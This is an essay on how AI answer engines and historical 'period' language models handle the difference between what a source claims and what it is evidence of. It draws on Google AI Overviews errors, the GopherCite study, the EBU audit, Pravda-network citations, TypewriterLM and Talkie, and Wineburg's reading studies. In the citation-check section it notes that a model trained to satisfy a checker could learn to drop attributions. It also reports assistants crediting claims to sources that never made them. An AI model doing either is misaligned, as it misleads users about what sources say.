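Google had just given American users AI Overviews, written summaries above its search results. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked Google how many Muslims had been president of the United States. Newsday quotes the reply: "The United States has had one Muslim president, Barack Hussein Obama." Obama is a Christian. The overview cited a historian's chapter that only mentioned the false theory that he is Muslim.

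Rebecca Anne Goetz wrote "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?" as a chapter for a collection that Sutton and Dochuk (2016) edited for Oxford University Press. Balmer (2016) reviewed the collection in *Political religion, sanctified politics* and was struck by how many ways its contributors described Obama. The descriptions he listed range from mainline Protestant to heedless secularist, and none of them is Muslim.

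In *Google takes down incorrect AI answer*, the reporter deHahn reproduced the error and found that the overview also cited a Wikipedia page on presidents' religions, which mentions the conspiracy theory. When he entered the same query without its question mark, the overview gave the correct answer, that there had been no Muslim president. Google removed the wrong answer, saying it violated the company's policies.

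Goetz's chapter would have been a sensible source for a user who asked about the rumour. The overview used it as testimony for a claim Goetz didn't make.

### How the distinction could have got lost

Google's public explanation doesn't cover this answer step by step, so what follows is an inference from the query, the cited pages and how such systems usually work.

1. *Search.* The chapter's title contains almost every important word in the query. People seldom bother to write that no president has been a Muslim unless they are answering the rumour, so a search for those words will mostly find pages about the rumour.
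2. *Select passages.* The title is a question, and a reader of the chapter would learn who had answered yes and why they were wrong. If the system kept only the title, or a paragraph describing what believers said, the model never saw that explanation.
3. *Write the answer.* "How many" invites a number. If Obama was the "first" Muslim president, there must have been at least one.
4. *Check the citation.* Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's account of the errors, says that the feature is built to show only information "backed up by top web results". A check that looked only for matching words would have found "Obama", "Muslim" and "president" in the title. A better check would have noticed that a question doesn't assert anything.

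The answer gives Obama's full name, as the title does, which weakly suggests that the model built its sentence from the title. But people who spread the rumour also liked to use his middle name. A 2009 commentary in The Washington Times argued that Barack Hussein Obama "would have to be considered America's first Muslim president", so the wording could have come from elsewhere on the web.

Mitchell blamed the last step, saying that the system couldn't tell that the citation didn't support the claim. The correct answer deHahn got suggests that the system could sometimes handle this subject, but it is weak evidence that the question mark caused the error. He reports only one comparison, and the search may have returned different pages the second time.

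### Rumours and jokes as facts

Google had made a similar mistake seven years earlier. *Google Home Served Up Conspiracy Theories About Barack Obama* (John, 2017) reports that when a BBC journalist asked Google's smart speaker whether Obama was planning a coup, it replied that he was planning a Communist one "at the end of his term". The speaker was reading out a featured snippet, a passage that Google's software automatically takes from a web page to answer a search.

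Google blamed a site with "inappropriate or misleading content", so the page had probably made the accusation itself. In that case, the error was a failure to judge testimony, whereas the 2024 overview misread a page that reported someone else's belief.

Satire causes a different problem, because its writers don't believe what they write. In 2024 Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that AI Overviews were advising people to eat one to three rocks a day, and traced the advice to *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Google explained that almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before and that hardly any serious pages discussed it. A geological software company had republished the joke on its website, so readers no longer had the newspaper's name to warn them. A high reliability score for the company's site would have made the error more likely.

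(Not every bad source was satirical. The Jakarta Post's *Google tweaking AI Overview after Obama Muslim blunder* (2024) traces another overview's advice, to put glue in pizza sauce, to a post on the discussion site Reddit.)

Google responded by limiting satire, restricting user-generated content where it might mislead, and blocking overviews for nonsensical queries. These changes would have helped with the answers about rocks and glue, but not the one about Obama, which drew on a scholarly chapter. Google's only stated remedies for misread pages were improved algorithms and the removal of answers that broke its rules. It also reported policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure covers harmful or otherwise prohibited answers, so it doesn't measure how often overviews were wrong.

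Newer tests suggest that errors this crude have become rarer, at least in chatbots. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery, though Russia had shelled it. Every chatbot caught the falsehood, and overall the chatbots challenged false claims more often than the search engines did.

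For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions over ten weeks. None repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions, though they were inconsistent about attributing claims to sources. This result and the NPR test's are encouraging, but the NPR test used falsehoods that its organisers had already identified. A chatbot can often find a rebuttal of such falsehoods online, but will rarely find one for an accusation in a small-town newspaper.

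### What a citation check tests

The most obvious remedy is to make a model show its evidence and then check that the evidence supports the answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tried this at Google's DeepMind laboratory in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Their system, GopherCite, searched the web, wrote an answer and attached a quotation from a page it had found. The software could force the quotation to match the page word for word.

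Paid raters then judged whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and *supported*, meaning the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. On ordinary factual questions, the best version of the system passed both tests 80% of the time.

The researchers also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers to be both plausible and supported. When they compared the same answers with lists of correct and incorrect ones, they judged only 22.2% to be truthful and informative. For example, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted a page about the drink's advertising slogan. It also said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

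Both quotations were genuine. The slogan is fine evidence of how the company advertises, but not of what the drink does.

Some of the gap came from how raters applied the test. They had instructions not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false, and their comments suggest they knew these claims weren't literally true. The firemen question is also so obviously about the novel that "burn them" seems a fair reply. Clearer instructions would probably have closed part of the gap.

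A harder problem is that sometimes no source states the true answer, so the system has nothing to quote. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain because someone had written an article debunking the 10% myth, but hardly anyone has written one explaining that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. Similarly, if the *Courier* was the only paper to name a cause for the 1919 mill strike, a system that must quote something will tend to favour its explanation over "nobody knows".

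GopherCite's training also did little to discourage quoting out of context. The program that scored its answers received only the selected quotation from the page. If the previous paragraph introduced the quotation with "the conspiracy theorists' argument runs as follows", the score couldn't reflect this.

It helps to separate three things that a citation check might test. Suppose a historian has written a chapter that quotes the *Courier*'s accusation against foreign agitators and rejects it. An answer engine could then produce any of these invented answers:

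| Answer | Page cited | Do the words appear? | Does the page make this claim? | Is the page good evidence for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign agitators caused the strike | The historian's chapter | Yes | No | No |
| Foreign agitators caused the strike | The *Courier* article | Yes | Yes | No |
| The *Courier* blamed foreign agitators | The *Courier* article | Mostly | No | Yes |

The first answer repeats the mistake about Obama, and checking it against a correct reading of the chapter will reveal the error. The second answer passes that check, although it uses a partisan article as testimony about something the article's writer was in a poor position to know.

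The third answer is correct, but a strict checker might reject it. The article blames agitators but doesn't contain the sentence "the *Courier* blames agitators". If the checker is given only a passage without the newspaper's name, the passage doesn't support the answer. A developer who trained a model to satisfy such a checker could teach it to drop the attribution and give the second answer.

Readers are unlikely to catch many of these errors. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

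### What the broadcasters found

Journalists have since checked citations in widely used products on a large scale. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They asked the assistants to use their own material where possible, and their journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers. The main results come from 2,709 answers to 30 questions that all the broadcasters asked:

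| Type of problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Confusing opinion with fact | 6% |

Like GopherCite's test, the sourcing question asked whether the cited source supported the claims. But the 31% also includes answers with no links and answers that vaguely credited a broadcaster, so it doesn't show how often assistants used a real source for the wrong purpose. Gemini accounts for much of the total. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of about 18% for the other three assistants, and 42% of its answers didn't link to any specific page.

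The figure for opinion and fact comes closer. Journalists judged whether an answer made clear what was opinion and attributed it to the right person. In one failure, Copilot told Radio-Canada that the United States was imposing tariffs equal to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, which several economists had refuted. A White House page would have supported Copilot's sentence, and would also have been excellent evidence for what Copilot should have written: that the White House gave this explanation.

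Copilot made the same mistake with an interview. It told Czech Radio that membership of NATO provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", without attributing the words to the politician who said them.

Sometimes an assistant recognised an opinion but attributed it to the wrong party. When the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini referred to "critics, including SVT and other news sources". SVT had reported on Orbán's critics but had not criticised him itself. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of climate change and the Los Angeles fires, but the conclusion came from a researcher at Imperial College London. These answers would mislead a user about what SVT or ZDF thought, even if every criticism of Orbán was correct and the researcher was right about the fires.

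Perplexity attributed a position to a broadcaster that had said nothing on the subject. It found no coverage from Georgian public broadcasting of whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

The EBU accepts that a partisan source such as the Kremlin's website may be appropriate for reporting the Russian government's official view. But Gemini relied on Kremlin and Russian embassy pages to answer how long Vladimir Putin had been president. Those pages may be reliable about the dates of his terms, but the Belgian evaluator complained that they left out the two constitutional changes that had helped him stay in office.

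The broadcasters have their own bias, since they were judging companies that use their journalism, and the same publication calls for publishers to have more control over that use. They also had to judge which problems were "significant", which may be one reason the rate of opinion problems varied from 1% to 17% between broadcasters. The published examples are more convincing than the percentages because they quote the answers and explain what was wrong. The instruction to use a broadcaster's material may also have contributed to some errors. The EBU suggests that this instruction may be why Gemini sometimes named broadcasters without linking to them.

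The assistants seem to have been improving quickly. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% of 362 answers in December 2024 to 3% of 237 answers six months later. The drop is too large to be due to chance alone, though the BBC switched some products from paid to free versions between the two rounds. Current models are much newer than those the broadcasters tested, so the 6% is probably too high for today's assistants.

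### Repeating *Pravda* and citing it

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. According to infoDOCKET (2025), the chatbots repeated the claims in about 34% of their answers, rebutted them in 48% and gave no answer in the rest.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) were sceptical of this result. They objected that NewsGuard hadn't published all its prompts or its coding rules, and that it had mixed up answers repeating a claim with answers flagging it as disinformation. But the published breakdown lists rebuttals separately, so the last objection is hard to assess without the coding rules.

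Their own study recorded two things about every answer: whether it supported the false claim, and whether it cited a Pravda site. In April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They used four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Their counts give this table:

| | Supported the false claim | Did not support it |
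|---|---|---|
| Cited a Pravda site | 4 | 30 |
| Cited no Pravda site | 17 | 365 |

Citing Pravda and repeating its claims were largely separate problems. The chatbots cited the network in 34 answers and supported a false claim in 21, but only four answers did both. Gemini never cited a Pravda site, yet it supported false claims more often than any other chatbot, in 13.5% of its answers. Anyone who audited these chatbots only by searching their citations for Pravda links would have found no problem with Gemini.

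Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim, ten presented the claim as part of "conflicting reports" and ten called it unverified or urged caution. Nine connected it with disinformation outlets or campaigns, and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as an outlet known for disinformation.

The nine and the one used the network roughly as a trace, to show who was spreading the claim. The ten that described conflicting reports still treated it as a witness that disagreed with other witnesses. A user could reasonably conclude from such an answer that the truth lay in between.

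Part of the confusion may come from the prompt, which told chatbots to end with a list of sources "used to support the answer". That left no obvious place to list a source they rejected.

The 34 citations are also weaker evidence than they look, because they came from only five of the 13 questions. Copilot produced 28 and Grok-2 produced six. No general question, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, led to a Pravda link. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cited the network mainly when little else was available, much as Google's system had found little about eating rocks except a joke. The researchers call their study preliminary, and newer models have since replaced all four chatbots.

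### Four kinds of failure

The cases fall into four kinds, though one answer can fit more than one. For example, the overview about Obama stated a false belief as fact and also attributed it to a historian who was only describing it.

- *A belief stated as fact.* This is the best measured of the four. Chatbots supported 5% of the false claims in the Pravda study, and the EBU found significant problems with opinion and fact in 6% of answers. The two figures aren't comparable, since one study asked about known falsehoods and the other about ordinary news.
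- *A claim credited to its critic*, or to someone who merely reported it. Researchers have measured this only as part of something else. The EBU's 6% includes misattributed opinions but doesn't count them separately. Its journalists also found incorrect or unverifiable claims about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's, but some of those may have credited the right outlet without linking to it.
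- *One outlet taken for the public.* When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity used a satirical column to explain that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could provoke hostility and shame. The column is evidence of what one humorist thought would amuse listeners or readers. ChatGPT similarly used a Reddit discussion to explain why East Germans vote for the far-right AfD. Neither study counted errors of this kind.
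- *Useful biased evidence discarded.* The Washington Times commentary now carries a correction stating that Obama is not a Muslim. It is useless as testimony about his religion, but a good source for what a conservative newspaper was willing to print about it in 2009. An assistant that excluded it from an answer about that coverage would be making this mistake. Neither study measured how often this happens.

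The last kind is especially hard to detect, because the answer may contain nothing false. Assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the broadcasters' study, but a low refusal rate doesn't rule out the problem, because an assistant can answer every question and still ignore the most informative page. To find such cases, researchers would need to know which pages the system retrieved and which it left out.

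They would also need to include more questions about what people said or believed. All 13 questions in the Pravda study were about whether something was true, so relying on the network could only make an answer worse. If a user asks what the network has been telling its readers about Armenia, an answer that cites one of its pages is better than one that cites none. Google's restrictions on satire and forums should reduce the number of jokes and rumours that overviews state as fact, but they could also remove evidence of what people joke about or believe, and none of the published error rates would show that loss.

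## Can a model trained only on old texts stand as evidence of past opinion?

Some researchers are now building models meant to repeat the beliefs of the past, including false ones that an answer engine should not state as fact. Before the First World War, for example, writers often blamed beriberi, a vitamin deficiency disease, on a fungus. A model trained only on texts from before the war would give dangerous medical advice, but its answers might show a historian what people at the time could read about the disease.

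A **period model** is a language model trained only on texts written before a chosen date. Its supporters hope it can serve as evidence of what people once thought, rather than as testimony about the world.

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that a model can't forget what it has learned, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget the war that followed. This is a problem for the simpler approach of asking an ordinary chatbot to answer as if it were 1913. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914. A program that estimates when prose was written most often dated the results to the twenty-first century, even when GPT-4o was given 20 examples. A much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 matched the period well, though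 its prose made less sense.

### Building a model that stops in 1913

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe building TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They collected about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English printed between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% came from books in Harvard's library. The rest included parliamentary debates, trial records and scientific papers, which added variety. They removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions, then trained the model on the whole collection about two and a half times over.

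For comparison, a team in Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoff dates. A non-profit project built Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie* as the largest period model they know of.

| Model | Size | Training text | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | about 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
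| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |

Old pages have to be scanned and transcribed, which introduces errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones, and 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. Newer AI transcribers make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts into the old text.

### How later knowledge gets in

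Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM for the year Czechoslovakia was founded, and it gave 1918, five years after its supposed cutoff. They traced the answer to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. The library catalogue listed the year the series started, so the date filter let in volumes printed decades later. An earlier version of the model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

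Later information has leaked into Talkie too. One version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter version has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern introductions and footnotes in reprinted books can also add later information.

To measure leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several period models about 1,744 historical events. To pass the strict test, a model had to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The better of TypewriterLM's two conversational versions passed on 0.1% of events after its cutoff, but on only 6.2% of events before it. A model that passes so rarely on events from before its cutoff could have been trained on a fair amount of later text without the test detecting it.

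A second test measured how improbable descriptions of events were under each model. For the period models, improbability rose around their cutoff dates, while for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, it changed fairly little. This is better evidence that the cutoffs mostly hold. But both tests check for knowledge of events, and leaked attitudes are a bigger concern for anyone studying opinion. Neither test would catch a 1960s preface that gently apologises for an author's views on race without mentioning a later event. Luo and colleagues accept that leaked social values are hard to detect.

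### Teaching conversation without modern text

TypewriterLM still needed fine-tuning before it could answer questions. Developers normally fine-tune models on examples written by modern people or chatbots, but these would have introduced present-day language and ideas.

Luo and colleagues took their answers from old books instead. Each answer could contain only words from one pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this", and a program discarded any answer that broke the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM on those examples to write more questions, which gave them 287,860 question-and-answer pairs.

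This keeps out modern vocabulary, but not necessarily modern opinions. For example, a passage arguing that women should not vote contains all the words needed to say that they should. A modern model also judged which pairs were good enough to keep, so its preferences may have influenced the selection.

Talkie's conversation training relied more on modern models. Levine and colleagues started with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade Talkie's answers, trained it towards the higher grades, and finished with conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this made its behaviour anachronistic. A smaller version of Talkie gave its answers in lists after this training. Historians looking for traces of the old texts therefore have good reason to prefer the version from before conversation training, though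 it is more awkward to use.

The cutoff is also only the *latest* date in the training text. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One reply to another question described James Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his expected successor. Somebody who quotes Talkie on the opinions of 1930 may therefore be quoting views from the 1850s.

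### Whose view of Macaulay?

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent a particular time and point of view. Its 866 questions are based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, newspapers, textbooks and novels. The researchers avoided famous authors because a model might have memorised their words. Each question has a frame that specifies a context, which may be as broad as "an American encyclopedia published in 1897" or as narrow as one author's book.

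One question is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. Macaulay was a British official who wrote a famous memorandum in 1835 in favour of teaching in English. The question is to be answered as Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician, nationalist and historian, would likely have answered it in a book of 1922. Basu himself answered that Indians had taken the lead, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay wrote.

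One of the wrong answers comes from an official commission in British India, which reported in 1882 that Macaulay's advocacy had tipped the decision in favour of English. This may well be true, since Indians could have founded the college first and Macaulay could still have settled government policy. The answer is wrong here only because the question asks for Basu's view, and it would be right if the frame named the commission. Very few tests of language models make the correct answer depend so directly on whose opinion the user wants.

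Underwood and colleagues score the answers in two ways. For models whose internal numbers are public, they can measure how probable the model finds each of several ready-made answers. If an answer consists of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, its average log-probability is

$$\ell=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid \text{frame},\text{question},w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The model "chooses" the answer with the highest value. Alternatively, the model writes its own answer. On simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares this with the authentic one and passes it if it is at least as good. On harder questions, Claude Sonnet 5 compares it with several authentic and wrong answers in pairs, and the researchers convert the wins and losses into a strength $\theta$, much as chess players get ratings:

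$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_a-\theta_b)}}$$

They set the scale so that an average authentic answer scores 90. (Six human judges checked 90 pairs. They agreed with each other 67% of the time and with the scoring 69% of the time, so fine distinctions between answers are shaky.)

The two methods rank the models very differently. The percentages below can be compared down a column but not between the two methods:

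| Model | Choosing: missing text | Choosing: period passages | Writing: missing text | Writing: period passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before conversation training | 39.5 | 24.9 | 1.5 | 12.6 |
| Talkie, after conversation training | 37.4 | 23.8 | 6.3 | 32.9 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | not tested | 93.0 | 71.4 |

The modern twin has the same design as Talkie and used the same amount of computing, but it was trained on web pages, so Talkie's lead over it must come mainly from the old texts. A modern model tends to assign higher probability to modern phrasing, which can outweigh the content in a long answer. GPT-6 Astra has an advantage in free writing because it is far more capable and can reason before it answers. It also needs to produce only one suitable passage, whereas to choose well, a model must assign sensible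 probabilities to sentences somebody else wrote.

Much of Talkie's lead may come from style. Further training on 119 old books raised a small modern model's score for choosing missing text from 8.6% to 36.2%, almost level with Talkie. So few books are unlikely to have taught the model, Qwen 2.5 7B, what a century of writers believed. Its score for choosing period passages rose only from 9.5% to 14.9%. Talkie itself scored 24.9% on that task, which is not much to rely on when each question has three to seven wrong answers.

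Current commercial models are very good at imitating the prose of a given period. When GPT-6 Astra writes as if in 1884, a program usually dates the result to within four years of that date. But the models exaggerate. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women are improbably pious.

In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the frames, so that GPT-5.4 might have to answer a question about India as an American fashion writer. Its score for written passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The drop shows that the model used the frames, but it kept about four-fifths of its score while answering as the wrong person. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell Basu's opinion from the commission's.

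### Conversations with 1930

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie to study living people. Most of us think that people used to be kinder and more honest than they are now, although decades of surveys give little support for this. The researchers wanted to know whether talking with a model from 1930 would weaken the belief.

The researchers recruited 240 adults in Britain and the United States and randomly assigned 121 to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants chatted with their model and played a guessing game with four unfinished sentences based on old survey questions. One was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support the household. Participants had up to three attempts to predict whether the model would call this good, bad or neither, and why. Before and after these tasks, they rated on a seven-point scale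 how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

The average rating of people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked with Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group. The perceived decline shrank by 0.79 points more in the Talkie group (95% interval 0.44 to 1.15), where on average it disappeared.

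The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the encounter changed people's minds, at least for a few minutes, since nobody tested them again later. It is less clear which part of the encounter changed them, because Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in size and style as well as date, and participants knew they were talking with a model from 1930. The two models also gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve topics. The topics, which included interracial marriage and same-sex relations, made a harsh judgment of the past more likely, even though a person who disapproves of interracial marriage can still place a high value on honesty.

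It is also unclear whether the participants' new opinion of 1930 was more accurate. Eight of the twelve topics came from early Gallup polls, and Talkie's answers matched the majority on five of them. Random guessing would match at least five of eight about 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so a mismatch could mean that Talkie was wrong or that public opinion had changed since 1930. Yakura and colleagues say that such conversations don't establish what people in the past believed. Their participants still thought less of the real people of 1930 after reading text that a model had generated, and a museum or school that offers visitors similar conversations should expect the same effect.

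### The case for using them as evidence

Psychologists can't survey people who have died, so Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, proposed giving questionnaires to models trained on historical texts instead. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes their hope that the answers of such "faux individuals" can "reflect the psychology of past societies". Göttlich and colleagues likewise want to extend measures of attitudes backwards in time, and to explore how people at the time reasoned about the future.

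Period models would also allow experiments that no archive can. In their 2025 paper, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens suggest training models with and without a particular group of writers, such as the "New Woman" novelists, to see how much those writers affected what the model writes about marriage. This would be useful, though it would measure the novels' influence on other text rather than on readers. The later *Chronologic* paper suggests taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how the probability a model assigns to it varies with the date, country and genre given in the prompt. Underwood and colleagues add that no model they tested is good enough for this yet.

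The most familiar objection concerns who got into print. Breen asked 70 copies of Talkie about their age, profession and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men, often living in London and working as physicians, journalists and the like. Göttlich and colleagues cite a researcher named Ahmad, who argues that period models inherit the inequalities that decided which archives survived, which ones institutions digitised, and in what languages. Opinion in the press can differ from public opinion even where everyone can read, and a library's books reflect public opinion less closely than its newspapers do. Training also gives a forgotten sermon about as much weight as a bestseller of the same length, unless the collection includes reprints.

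In an interview with Scientific American, Varnum suggested adjusting the models' answers to allow for this bias, or checking them against other historical records. Checking is the better idea, because researchers can give more weight only to groups that left some writing in the collection.

Models also blend disagreements. Take the invented strike of 1919, which the *Courier* blamed on foreign agitators. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of what a model read about strikes came from the employers' side, where nine writers in ten blamed agitators, and 30% from the strikers' side, where one in ten did. A model that reproduced this mixture perfectly would blame agitators with probability

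$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$$

A historian who saw only the 66% couldn't tell this bitter division from a country where every group was about equally inclined to blame the strikers. If the model always gave the likeliest answer, the strikers' view would vanish. Asking it to answer as a striker could help, but only if its training texts included enough writing by strikers to make the answer more than a guess.

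The most important objection for source criticism is that nobody wrote the model's answer. As Langlois and Seignobos noted, a document proves at least that somebody once had the idea in it, whereas a generated sentence proves only that a certain model produced it in response to a certain prompt. SourceForge's *History LLMs* describes the Ranke-4B models as "aggregate witnesses" to the textual culture of their time, but unlike a witness, a model saw nothing that it could be cross-examined about.

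Still, the sentence has some value as evidence, because the model learned from things people did write. If only those texts shaped the model, the data-processing inequality applies, as it did to the *New York Journal*, and the answers can't contain more information about past opinion than the texts do. But the answers may be a faster way to get at that information, since nobody can read 54 billion tokens. If later writing leaked into the training data, the condition no longer holds. The leak might even improve the answers, if a historian of the 1950s had described the opinions of 1913 well, but then the model would be presenting the historian's testimony as if it came from 1913.

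### What a historian could cite

A historian could cite TypewriterLM as evidence about the collection it was trained on, which is mostly Harvard's pre-1913 books. If the model assigns a higher probability to one explanation of poverty than to another, that suggests the explanation was more common in such books. Luo and colleagues have released the collection along with the model, so the historian can also search the books, count how often each explanation appears, and identify the authors and dates.

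She shouldn't cite a view's absence from a model's output as evidence that nobody held it. If TypewriterLM never mentions an objection to child labour, it may have failed to learn that objection, as it failed to learn most events in its own period.

Suppose she wants to know whether Americans around 1919 blamed strikes on foreigners, and tries Talkie. A sensible procedure would be:

1. *Vary the question.* She uses the version from before conversation training, specifies the year and the kind of writer, and tries many wordings. An answer that appears under only one wording may reflect the wording.
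2. *Ask the modern twin.* If the model trained on web pages blames foreigners just as often, she has no reason to credit the old texts for Talkie's answer.
3. *Find documents.* She looks for articles and speeches that make the accusation, and checks the date of each volume as well as the date its series began.
4. *Look for people who rarely got into print.* Union minutes, private letters and police reports may show whether the strikers' neighbours agreed.

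She would then cite the documents and mention Talkie only as what led her to look for them. Talkie might also write her a convincing *Courier* editorial about the strike, but if she can't find a real one, she can't attribute the accusation to a newspaper.

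## How can people and models be taught the distinction?

The historian who uses Talkie only to find documents, and then cites those, relies on habits that take years to learn. Psychologists studied how people acquire such habits long before anyone tried to teach them to models. Their work shows which parts of the skill improve with teaching and which parts teachers tend to leave out.

### Historians and students with the same documents

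In *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, Wineburg (1991) asked eight historians and eight high-school students to think aloud as they read about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution in 1775. The eight documents included a letter, a diary entry, a passage from a school textbook and an extract from a novel. The historians checked a document's author before reading it 98% of the time, compared with 31% for the students.

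The students had high grades and had studied history for four years. Some of the historians were specialists in other fields, such as medieval Europe or Japan, and two students knew more of the names and terms from the Revolution than one of the historians did. Wineburg concluded that the groups had different ideas of what a text is. The students read to gather information, while the historians asked what the writer was trying to do to his readers.

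The historians and students disagreed most clearly about the textbook passage. In it, the American farmers "stood their ground", which the accounts from both sides contradict. The historians ranked it the least trustworthy document, below the novel. One student with perfect grades ranked it first because it was "just reporting the facts".

Checking the author first also helps a reader remember where a detail came from. One student distrusted the novel when he first read it, but by the last document he had absorbed parts of it into his picture of the battle. A historian who half-remembered that the colonists had lined up "in regular order" went back to look for the source, found it was the novel, and dropped the detail. An answer engine that presents a passage without its newspaper's name makes this kind of check impossible.

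The historians sometimes read too much into a source's wording, though. Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale, used the word "peasants" in his diary when describing who had fired first, and two historians took this as a sign of class contempt. Wineburg points out that the word could be an insult at the time, but could also simply mean people who worked the land. One word is weak evidence of what Stiles thought of his neighbours, and using a source as a trace can go wrong just as using it as testimony can.

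The study had only 16 readers, and the historians differed from the students in age and education as well as training. It's good evidence that the two groups read differently, but it can't show what would make a student read like a historian.

### The first Thanksgiving, painted three centuries later

Wineburg and his colleagues at Stanford later wrote short tests of these habits. One task in the Stanford History Education Group's *Historical Assessments of Thinking* (2017) shows a painting by J. L. G. Ferris, *The First Thanksgiving 1621*, and gives its date as 1932. Students must say whether it helps historians understand how the Wampanoag and the Pilgrim settlers got on in 1621. To earn the top mark, they have to say that it doesn't and explain why the 311-year gap matters.

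Very few university students managed this. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, the researchers tested 127 students at state universities on the West Coast, and only one of the 78 in their first two years explained the problem. Reports differ on the other 49. Stanford says 20% of them succeeded, or about ten students, but History News Network's *Do historians miss the ideals of assessment, as some have suggested?* gives the number as two. In Bunk's *Do We Know What History Students Learn?*, the researchers say that students who ignored the gap either took the picture at face value or judged it by whether it matched what they already believed.

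One sample answer shows how a suspicious reader can still go wrong. A student wrote that the painter was a white European who wanted to encourage more foreign expeditions. The Digital Inquiry Group, which publishes the marking guide, gives the answer partial credit for considering motive, but notes that there weren't many such expeditions in the 1930s, when the painter was working.

A bigger limitation is that the task asks only about 1621. A student can get full marks by rejecting the painting, without considering what else it might be evidence of. History Connected's *Rethinking the First Thanksgiving* uses the same painting as evidence of how Americans of Ferris's time wanted to remember their origins. One painting can't establish what Americans in general wanted, but it's a reasonable place to start.

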